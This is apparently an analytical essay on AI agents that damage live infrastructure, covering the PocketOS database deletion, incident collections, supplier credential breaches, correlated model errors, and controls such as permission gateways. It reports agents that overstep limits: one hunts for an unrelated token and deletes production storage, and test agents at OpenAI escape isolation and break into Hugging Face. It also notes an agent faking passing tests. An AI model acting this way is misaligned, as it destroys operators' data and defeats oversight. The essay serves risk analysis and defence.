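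The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the product for testing changes. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for the access token this required and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete storage.

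The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway's software immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database, not a staging copy. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The route was a short version of the credential chains that Dunagan and his colleagues mapped at a large organisation. The agent could read files on the machine, one file held the token, and the token controlled Railway's storage. When critics on social media said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. His reply fairly describes how reach differs from permissions, but the critics also had a point, because the agent could use the token only because it could read the file.

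Railway's own account confirms most of the story. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The older API request that the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

The deletion appeared to have erased the backups too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but the next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving at rental desks to collect cars they had booked during those three months. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

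Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so accounts that rely on it alone make the loss sound permanent. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, in case it lost a data centre. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. It adds that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

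More than 30 hours after the deletion, though, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Most of the delay seems to have come from finding out whether recovery was possible rather than from carrying it out. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, which probably added to the delay.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it gave full control. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone would presumably have stopped the agent from reaching the live database. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and if those belonged to the live product, even a project token might have been enough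 to delete its storage. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited mainly by where they work, not by what they can do there. (He also lists a login method with more detailed permissions, but Railway designed that for outside applications.)

Crane also blames Cursor, because the agent had instructions not to do this kind of thing. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to account for a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not match the real cause. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a disk at Railway isn't a git command, though the rule's purpose clearly covered it.

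Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

The agent's behaviour explains more of the damage at PocketOS than at AWS. A script would have stopped when its credential failed. A person might have deleted the wrong disk, but would probably have used the website, where the deletion could be undone, and would have had little reason to search unrelated files for another token. The excessive permission was again necessary for the damage, but at PocketOS the agent first had to find the token that granted it.

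### Collections of reported failures

In both cases the agent seems to have tried to repair something by deleting it, and there are other reports of this. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo described asking Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. He wrote that the agent deleted the database and its disk and left an empty one in their place. Nobody seems to have verified his account, and a few such reports can't establish how common the problem is.

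Larger collections can at least show what kinds of failure people report. Cyera, a data-security company, searched 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) report in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that in 188 of these, an autonomous system did harm in a company's live systems without any attacker. They used an AI model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand.

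They put 137 incidents under "real-world damage" and divided these into four types. Their text and their chart give different counts.

| Type of damage | Count in the text | Count in the chart | Example from the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 65 | 69 | An agent left alone for about 40 minutes deleted user profiles and project files from a Windows drive |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 | An agent recreated cloud resources and caused an outage |
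| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 | An agent faked passing tests, which hid broken code |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 | An agent stuck in a loop ran up cloud charges |

The collection also has 59 incidents of poor access control or bypassed safeguards and 22 of exposed data. In one, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, but it moved nearly his whole balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency tied to the dollar), into another account. Adding the 59 and 22 to the 137 gives 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

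Some cases don't involve an agent working on a company's infrastructure. The disruptions include robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. One of the data exposures involved a Sears customer-service chatbot whose records were in a publicly accessible database. That seems more like a storage mistake than something the chatbot did.

The summaries can also be one-sided. Halamish and Tokarev give the Financial Times's version of the AWS outage without Amazon's reply. They also say that the PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups, but leave out that Railway had recovered the data a month before they published.

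Their most useful finding is that in almost all the deletions, a coding agent could run commands or edit a code repository, and could run a destructive command without having to get confirmation. Similarly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had turned on automatic approval in many of the cases it examined. But neither collection shows how often people work this way without losing anything, so we can't tell from them how much a confirmation step reduces the risk.

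Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of autonomous coding tools. If those 27 are among the 188, at most 161 date from the six months to May 2026, and the monthly average rose from about 2.5 cases to as many as 27, or roughly elevenfold. Over the same period, more people used such agents and journalists became more interested in their failures. If use grew more than elevenfold, the average task became safer even though reports increased.

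The paper acknowledges that its sources favour dramatic, public incidents, so less visible failures are almost certainly undercounted. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a falsified record may sit in a company's accounts for months, and by then nobody may connect it to an agent. Hidden corruption could therefore be more common than deletion, although the table suggests the opposite.

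*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents another collection with a similar limit. Of its 290 reports, 158 are confirmed incidents and 49 are demonstrations of what an attacker could do, according to *Study breakdown*. The two collections may overlap, so adding their totals could count some incidents twice.

### Failures of conventional automation

Automation was making destructive mistakes well before AI agents arrived. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, by Google engineers Perot and Schulman, describes an attempt to wipe the disks in one rack of Google's content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of popular files close to users. Because of a bug, a query selected every server in the network instead, and Diskerase, the company's disk-wiping process, wiped them all.

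Users' requests slowed down, Google's internal network became congested, and engineers spent two days cleaning up by hand. In its notes on Google's site reliability book, the podcast Coding Blocks describes the failure slightly differently, saying the process wiped almost all the machines after someone ran it a second time.

Bugs of this kind are easy to write. A program might build a list of machines to erase and pass it to another program that treats an empty list as "no restriction". If the first program correctly finds nothing left to erase, the second erases everything. Each program works correctly when tested alone, and a test with one rack might never reveal the problem.

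The engineer had permission to erase a rack and the automation had permission to erase disks, but nothing limited how many servers one request could affect. Elsewhere in the chapter that describes this failure, Google praises automation because "Decoupling operator from operation is very powerful," but that decoupling also let one engineer's request for one rack wipe a whole network.

AWS's October 2025 outage also involved programs doing their ordinary jobs at the wrong moment. Two programs clashed over DynamoDB's directory entries, and *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US-EAST-1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure* explains that this left an empty record. The directory still answered requests for DynamoDB's address, but the answer contained no addresses. A rule against publishing an empty record would probably have stopped the failure there.

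The DynamoDB disruption affected more than 75 AWS services, according to Converge Digest. It lasted about as long as the reported interruption to Cost Explorer but did far more damage because so many other services depend on DynamoDB. How far a failure spreads can depend more on which service fails than on whether an AI agent or an ordinary program started it.

In an earlier incident, in 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion. Google's copies in other regions didn't protect the fund, but a backup with another supplier did, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). A copy outside the original's failure domain also rescued PocketOS's customers, but unlike the fund, Crane spent a weekend not knowing that his copy existed.

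### What is new and what is old

Many of the conditions behind the agents' failures existed long before anyone connected a language model to a cloud account. People already gave programs overly broad permissions, kept backups beside the original data and let deletions take effect at once. Speed was also a risk before agents. Several practitioners in LeadDev's article worry that agents act faster than people can supervise, but Google's automation had already wiped a whole network of servers by mistake.

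The cases differ more in who chose the destructive step and whether a narrower permission would have prevented it.

| Failure | Who or what chose the destructive step | Would a narrower permission have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | An agent, by the Financial Times's account | Yes |
| PocketOS | An agent | Yes |
| Google's disk erasure | An engineer chose to erase disks; a bug chose which ones | Probably not |
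| DynamoDB | Programmers, when they wrote the software | Probably not |

Google's process needed permission to erase any server's disks, and AWS's programs needed permission to change DynamoDB's records. Without those permissions, the software would have been useless. The agents used permissions that their tasks probably didn't require. Least privilege would have helped more in the agents' cases than in the older ones, which partly supports Amazon's emphasis on access.

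The Cursor failure is new in that nobody had written the destructive step beforehand. Google's engineers could have found the faulty query by reading the code, at least in principle, and AWS's could have found the conflict between its programs. No line of code specified that Cursor's agent should delete a disk when a credential didn't match. A reviewer could have prevented this only by imagining it first or by limiting what any action could do.

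The same difference makes agents harder to repair. Once an engineer fixes a faulty query, the same input no longer selects every server, and a test can confirm it. Railway could change its API so that a deletion waits 48 hours, but that doesn't make the agent any less likely to attempt one. A new instruction or a better model may make an attempt less likely, but someone would have to run the agent many times in similar situations to find out by how much.

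Agents can also treat a barrier as part of the problem to solve. When its credential didn't match, the PocketOS agent looked for another one. Companies rely, perhaps without knowing it, on the fact that a program without access usually stops, and this behavior weakens that protection.

The people who can set off such a failure may also have less experience than before. Abdelwahab says that Railway's early users were mostly engineers, but many customers now arrive through an agent and know much less about infrastructure. Someone whose agent handles the hosting might not know that a token exists, whereas an engineer who created one ten years ago might have guessed how much it could do.

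### The missing denominator

None of these cases shows whether agents fail more often than people or scripts. That would take the number of tasks agents carried out with permission to change live systems, including all the ones where nothing went wrong. It would also take the share of failures that became public:

failure rate = (reported failures ÷ share of failures reported) ÷ number of tasks

The 65 deletions in Cyera's text are consistent with very different deletion rates. If half of all such deletions became public and agents carried out a billion tasks, the rate would be 130 in a billion, or 0.13 per million. If only one in 100 became public and agents carried out 10 million tasks, the rate would be 6,500 in 10 million, or 650 per million, which is 5,000 times the first rate.

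Probably only a small share of failures like the one at Cost Explorer become public. That outage was too minor for an AWS summary, and outsiders learned of the agent's part in it because employees spoke to a newspaper. Crane told his own story, which many founders would rather not do. People outside a company will hardly ever hear about a mistake that an engineer spots and reverses within ten minutes.

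A fair comparison also needs the same figures for people and scripts doing similar work. Companies tend to give agents routine tasks and keep the hard ones for engineers, so an agent could have a better record than an engineer and still be the worse choice for a difficult repair. The comparison must also account for how much damage the failures cause.

Amazon is better placed than most to compare how often engineers and agents make mistakes, because both work on the same systems and the company already writes up its failures internally. It could take one kind of repair, count how often each group attempted it with the same permissions, and check a random sample of those attempts for unreported mistakes.

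## How failures could spread across organisations

The failures at PocketOS and Cost Explorer each mostly hurt one company and its customers. A failure could spread further if a supplier holds credentials for many customers, if many companies rely on the same model and it makes the same error at each of them, or if a cloud service goes down along with the tools for repairing it. These dependencies are the basis of an argument that an ordinary mistake could one day cause a catastrophe.

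### Suppliers with many customers' credentials

A supplier whose software works inside its customers' systems needs a credential from each of them. Often this is an OAuth token, which lets one program act inside another without the user's password. A supplier with 1,000 customers may therefore keep 1,000 tokens in one store, and anyone who gets into it can enter all of those customers' accounts.

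Many companies had connected Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent, from the sales-software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many of these Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Larsen, who works for Google's threat intelligence group, said the group knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This was a deliberate attack rather than an agent's error, and it depended on Drift's tokens, not its AI.

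The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords and AWS access keys. Compromising a sales tool could therefore give an attacker the credentials to enter a company's cloud account.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. However, the attacker could enter only the Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

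In April 2026, a similar theft hit customers of Anodot, whose software monitors cloud costs and performance. *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026) dates the first sign to 4 April, when Anodot reported broad outages in its connections to several data services. By 7 April, the press was reporting that thieves had used Anodot's tokens to access data from more than a dozen customers. Most of the thefts targeted data that customers stored with Snowflake, a cloud database company, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*.

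One victim was the video-game company Rockstar Games, which said the thieves had accessed a limited amount of "non-material company information". Jacobs explains in *Rockstar Games hit with ransom demand after third-party data breach* that tools like Anodot's often need high-level permissions to spot unusual costs, and that requests made with Anodot's tokens could have blended in with the company's normal traffic. A mistaken request from a supplier's own agent would be just as hard to detect, because it would come from the expected program with a valid token.

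A company may not know which suppliers it depends on. In another breach disclosed that April, an attacker got into Vercel, a platform that many companies use to deploy websites, through an AI tool called Context.ai. Vercel says one of its employees had used the tool. Context.ai said Vercel wasn't its customer (The Hacker News, 2026), so a review of Vercel's contracts would presumably have missed the connection.

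The largest of these cases spread through an automatic download. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call more than 100 language models in one format, downloaded the altered version without checking it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations were affected. 24tv.ua's Ukrainian news report *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* adds that security firms counted stolen credentials from 434,000 software pipelines. It quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont saying some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later.

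### From a theft to a mistake

An attacker who steals 700 tokens will usually try to use as many as possible, but a supplier's agent that makes a mistake is probably working for one customer at the time and will damage only that customer's systems. The mistake would reach other customers only if it were part of something the supplier runs for everyone, such as a software update, a shared instruction or a nightly clean-up job. In the Trivy case, a bad update spread quickly because pipelines installed it automatically, and an accidental fault could spread the same way.

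Sharing a supplier, like merging the shop's agents, can reduce the number of failures while making the worst one much bigger. Suppose 700 companies each run their own tool, and each tool has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure, so about seven companies have one each year. If all 700 move to a better-run supplier with a 0.5% chance a year of a failure that affects everyone, the expected number falls to 3.5 a year. But all 700 companies would then fail at once, about once every 200 years.

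A supplier can probably help seven customers whose failures are spread over a year, but 700 customers with failures in the same week would have to queue for the same engineers. Customers might overlook this delay when they assume they could get help from the supplier.

### The same wrong answer in many places

Two companies with no supplier in common might still make the same mistake because their agents use the same language model, or models that err in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models answering 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032.

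In the smaller collection, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. After accounting for other features such as accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points in one collection and seven in the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

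Shared errors can also weaken the check when a company has a second model review an agent's plans. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its repairs wrong and the checker misses 10% of bad repairs. If their errors are independent, 0.2% of all repairs are wrong and get past the checker. If the checker shares half of the agent's errors, it misses at least half of the bad repairs, so at least 1% of all repairs are wrong and get past it.

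The same team simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers ranking applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Not all of that gap is error, since good judges should also agree that some people don't suit a job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher figures for forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper notes that some answers may have been in the models' training data. Its measure of error, the forecast probability minus the outcome, also easily produces high correlations. Two forecasters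 who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without showing any knowledge.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. Now suppose each model answers 95% of the easier half correctly and 65% of the harder half, with errors still independent within each half. Each model still averages 80%, but both fail on (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2, or about 6.3%, of all questions, because the same questions are hard for both.

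Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, though some wrong answers may be more plausible than others. When a company's agent and checker both fail, the cause affects the remedy but not the damage. A model from another developer won't help much if the question is hard for every model, and perhaps for people too.

None of these studies tested operations work, so their percentages don't apply to it. Models in a benchmark all read the same question, whereas operations agents read their own companies' logs and take many steps, and a small difference at one step can lead two copies of the same model to act differently. But Palcuie saw Claude misread the same kind of graph six or seven times, so at least some operational errors are systematic. Researchers could measure how often different models make the same operational errors by running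 several models on the 754 recorded faults in *Cloud-OpsBench* and counting how often they blame the same wrong cause.

Even if a model makes the same error everywhere, companies will usually encounter it on different days. But a shared event can trigger the error at many companies at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent in a cloud region that slows down for ten minutes. Each agent misdiagnoses the slowdown as a shortage of servers at its own company and requests ten more. The region then receives requests for 10,000 new machines while it is already slow. Engineers might make the same mistake, but they would act at different speeds and some would try something else.

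The number of companies that would respond alike depends on how many use the same model. No such count exists for operations, but coding gives some idea of how widely one tool can spread. Claude Code alone makes 4.5% of all public commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each company may have good reason to pick the most accurate model, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which such choices leave everyone worse off because the failures coincide. It also cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions. Companies might therefore be able to use different models without giving up accuracy, although the errors Kim's team measured suggest they would have to choose them carefully.

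### When the repair tools fail too

An operations agent needs a working model, a login service, recent monitoring data and a cloud provider that accepts its requests. If any of these depends on the service that has failed, the agent can't repair that service. Starting new virtual machines is a common repair, for instance, but customers had trouble doing this during the DynamoDB outage.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a second site where customers can recover their dashboards and alerts when a cloud region goes down. Datadog has a commercial interest in promoting this, but monitoring hosted in the same place as the systems it monitors can fail with them. But a second monitoring site doesn't help an AI agent whose model is unavailable. An engineer who relies on Claude to diagnose Anthropic's own servers could lose it during an outage, when it would be most useful.

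Stopping a failure can also cut customers off from their tools. When Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, every customer lost the connection, including any that the attacker hadn't touched. In November 2026, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, shut down key services after an attack exposed all its users' live tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). If a supplier of operations agents had to do the same, all its customers would go back to manual repairs on the same day, some in the middle of an outage.

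A company may reasonably accept this risk. Suppose it has 50 outages a year, and its agent shortens 49 of them from an hour to ten minutes, saving about 41 hours of downtime. The remaining outage takes the agent down too, and the engineers, who are out of practice, need ten hours to fix it instead of five. The company still saves about 36 hours over the year. But other companies in the same cloud region have accepted the same risk, so they all have the extra five hours of downtime on the same day.

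### Agents in AI developers' own systems

AI developers use agents to help build new models, work that includes running computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists "standing up the infrastructure" among the engineering tasks involved. An error in this work could affect both the developer and the companies that later install what it makes.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The figures cover research and engineering together, so they don't show how many agents can change live infrastructure.

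In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring screens every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a person.

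These numbers describe the monitoring and don't measure how often the agents were wrong. With a billion decisions a month, an undetected error rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 errors a month. If the monitor uses a model similar to the agents', it may miss some of the same mistakes, as the judges did in Kim's experiment.

The best-documented failure inside an AI developer happened at OpenAI in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

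The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident therefore doesn't fit neatly under either error by an authorised agent or attack by an outsider. Like the agent at PocketOS, these agents met an obstacle in their task and looked for access that nobody had meant them to have.

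The damage inside OpenAI began before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and restarted the tests. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers). OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed some of its largest training runs. It says the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked.

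In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how far this went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public account of the earlier warnings and the later cluster access therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

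OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the model's training runs. Training then rewarded these attempts, and this weakness in the training systems may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July tests.

An ordinary mistake could spread in a similar way. Suppose an agent that manages training data wrongly deletes the examples that teach a model to stop when it lacks permission. The developer's tests might catch the flaw before release. If they didn't, every company that used the new model in its operations agent would inherit it, however carefully the company had limited its suppliers' access.

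### From a local outage to a catastrophe

Here "catastrophe" means deaths or lasting harm in many places, not just an expensive outage. The argument that an operations agent's error could cause one needs five premises:

1. Organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals, power grids and payment systems, will let agents change their live systems.
2. Many of those agents will share a supplier, a model or a cloud, so that one fault can affect many organisations at once.
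3. The fault will cross the boundaries between customers and regions before anyone stops it.
4. People won't be able to repair the damage quickly, because their tools have failed too and they have lost the skill to work by hand.
5. Essential services won't be able to keep going without those systems until the repair is done.

All five premises have to be true for the same fault. If each is 80% likely to be true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 30% each, it is about 0.2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the result depends heavily on how one judges each premise.

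**Agents in essential services.** The credentials stolen in the Trivy case came from organisations including the German railway company Deutsche Bahn and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to 24tv.ua. Operators of essential services evidently use some of the same software as everyone else. That doesn't mean they let agents change the systems that run trains or settle trades, and they have good reasons to be slower to do so than a software start-up. But they will probably allow it more over time, since their engineers also get called at night to fix problems.

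**Shared dependence.** The supplier breaches are strong evidence for this premise. Some of the risk would remain even if every company switched off its agents, because companies crowded onto a few clouds long before AI agents existed, and AWS's October 2025 outage was not caused by a language model. But agents add another layer of dependence. A company that splits its systems between two clouds to avoid relying on either may run the same model in both. Concentration also has a benefit, since it let Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the attacker for all customers in one day.

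Providers separate their customers and regions to stop a fault from spreading, and this often works. In May 2026, attackers copied source code and internal business information from Grafana Labs, a monitoring company. The company found no evidence that they had reached customers' production systems, according to The Hacker News' *Grafana GitHub Breach Exposes Source Code via TanStack npm Attack* (2026). That separation may have mattered a great deal, since Grafana Labs' customers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia (Tech.co, *Open Source Software Maker Grafana Labs Was Hacked*). In August, an attacker got into a database of operational records that Checkly, another monitoring company, kept with an outside vendor. Checkly's *Metabase Security Incident* says the attacker didn't reach its production platform, though the company advised some customers to replace their credentials.

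Separating systems doesn't contain damage when one identity has valid access to both sides. Google Cloud's deletion of the Australian fund's infrastructure also removed the copies in other regions. Keeping copies in several regions protects customers well against a data centre failure, but much less well against a request that every region accepts. Separate customer accounts can be exposed in the same way. Attackers used Drift's tokens to enter hundreds of Salesforce accounts without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's own platform.

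A related reply is that the known outages caused by agents have all been local, but this is weak statistical evidence. If agents have been changing live systems for two years without a catastrophe, the calculation used earlier for clean restarts rules out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 78%. The individual cases are more informative because they show where the damage stopped. Cost Explorer went down in one part of AWS, and PocketOS had a copy at another site. The OpenAI agents crossed into other companies' systems but caused no reported outage for the public.

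**Repair without the tools.** Palcuie's worry that engineers will lose their skills is plausible, but there is little evidence on how quickly this happens. Most people who now run large systems learned to do so before agents existed. A review that METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, as summarised by Globaia, found that AI was speeding up researchers' work but couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. If people still do essential work there, engineers at an ordinary company probably haven't handed over everything either. In ten years that may no longer be true. A company that follows Google in letting manual skills go is relying on its guardrails to keep working when its agents fail.

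**How long essential services can wait.** This premise has the least support. The DynamoDB disruption affected a huge number of companies but lasted less than a day. PocketOS's customers kept their rental desks open without the lost data, though the work was miserable. A hospital might manage on paper for a day but be in serious trouble after two weeks. A catastrophe would therefore probably require an outage far longer than DynamoDB's, or the permanent loss of data that many organisations can't recreate.

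A fault could cause that kind of loss if it deleted both live data and backups at many organisations, or if it slowly corrupted records and nobody noticed until the good backups had expired. Neither has happened on such a scale, and both would have to get past boundaries that have often contained failures. The evidence suggests that a disruption lasting hours or days across many companies is quite likely at some point, whether or not an agent starts it. A catastrophe is possible but much less likely, though the risk will grow if operators of essential services let the agents that run their live systems reach their backups too.

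## Technical limits on reach and damage

A company can build controls into the systems an agent acts on to block its access to backups and most other things it doesn't need. These controls don't depend on the agent understanding the situation, so they still work when it misdiagnoses a fault. But they slow down some repairs, and somebody has to write the rules correctly.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

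Many teams begin with an instruction to the agent, such as "never delete anything in production". The language model's output depends on that instruction, but also on the alert, the logs and everything else in its working memory. The model usually complies. But the cloud provider does not receive the instruction, so if the model writes a deletion request anyway, the provider checks the credential and the role as usual and deletes the resource.

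Classmethod's guide to Kiro treats instructions of this kind as a way to prevent some mistakes, and relies on AWS permissions alone for security. Suppose an agent follows its instruction 99.9% of the time and encounters 5,000 situations a year in which deleting something looks like a reasonable repair. It will make about five deletions a year. If its role lacks permission to delete, it will make none, however often it ignores the instruction.

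Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad attempts. They can also express requests that are hard to turn into permissions, such as that the AI tool ask before restarting anything during a sale.

A supplier can also build limits into the ordinary code around the model, for example by having it reject every command that contains the word "delete". Such limits are much more reliable than instructions, but they apply only to commands that go through that code. An agent can bypass them if it finds a key and calls the provider directly, as the one at PocketOS did.

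AWS recommends that the systems holding the data make the final decision on access. "The agent acts as an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper," the company says in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026). In its example, sales and finance employees share one agent. Each request includes the employee's department, and the database returns only that department's records. If the agent mistakenly requests finance records for a salesperson, the database doesn't return them.

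### One change, from proposal to rollback

At the online shop, the agent has worked out that an engineer's edit to the firewall's block list broke payments, and it proposes removing one domain from the list. In a sound process, that proposal would have to pass several independent controls before it changed the firewall.

The agent first signs in under its own identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview feature that uses information from the service running each agent to distinguish between agents that share a role. Customers can use these identities in access rules and to find each agent's actions in the activity log.

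Next, the agent fills in a structured request that names the action, the firewall and the domain. It can't send a free-form command. In the design described in InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, the agent can call only the tools that a gateway lists, with the inputs each tool accepts. (A gateway here is a program that receives every request from an agent and decides whether to pass it on.)

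The gateway then sends the request to a separate policy program, which contains no language model. InfoQ's sample has four rules:

- The agent must have permission to change that environment. One agent may change everything, for example, while another may not touch production.
- The infrastructure plan must have the same digital fingerprint as one that somebody registered beforehand.
- The plan must not be a destructive one.
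- The request must arrive during working hours.

If any rule fails, nothing runs. For a risky change, the gateway can return "pending" until a person approves it in another system. InfoQ recommends that the check take less than a tenth of a second, because teams will bypass a slow gateway.

Once the request has passed, the shop issues a credential that can edit this one firewall and soon expires. AWS role sessions last at least 15 minutes and one hour by default, according to D3 Security's *AWS IAM*. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so it would have finished well before even a 15-minute credential expired. A short lifetime mainly protects against someone finding and using an old credential later. The narrow permission is the main limit on damage during the task.

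A short-lived program called a runner makes the change in an isolated workspace and then deletes the workspace. The agent never holds the credential. The shop could first try a database change on a copy. MarketBeat reports that AWS has previewed a feature that gives agents isolated versions of a production database for this purpose.

Before editing the block list, the runner saves the old entry. A separate program checks for, say, 15 minutes whether customers can pay. If they still can't by the end, it puts the entry back. It should restore only that entry, because restoring an old copy of the whole list would wipe out any edit an engineer made in the meantime. If the agent was wrong about the cause, the shop has lost 15 minutes and briefly unblocked one domain.

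InfoQ presents its sample gateway as an illustration, not production-ready code, and the sample contains mistakes that show how such gateways can go wrong.

### How AWS authorises each change

The "directed actions" that AWS added to DevOps Agent in August 2026 follow much of this sequence. Once an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which is a second list of permissions that applies only to that session. The agent can do only what both lists allow:

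effective permission = role's permissions ∩ session policy's permissions

Suppose the role allows any change to any network, and the session policy allows the agent only to add one route to one routing table. The agent can then add that route and do nothing else. If the customer's role covers only databases, the role and the session policy have no permissions in common, and the request fails even though the operator approved it. AWS's ready-made role is so broad that it rarely restricts the agent further, so nearly all the limits come from the session policy.

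AWS also refuses some operations even when an operator approves them. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, lists them from the company's documentation:

- **Deletions.** The agent won't delete servers, storage buckets, database tables and the like. AWS wants operators to do this themselves, with their own credentials.
- **Changes to a permissions boundary.** This is a cap that an administrator puts on what an identity can ever do. An agent that could change it could loosen its own restrictions.
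- **Passing a role to another service.** An agent that can't read the customer database might otherwise start a server with a role that can, and use the server to read it.

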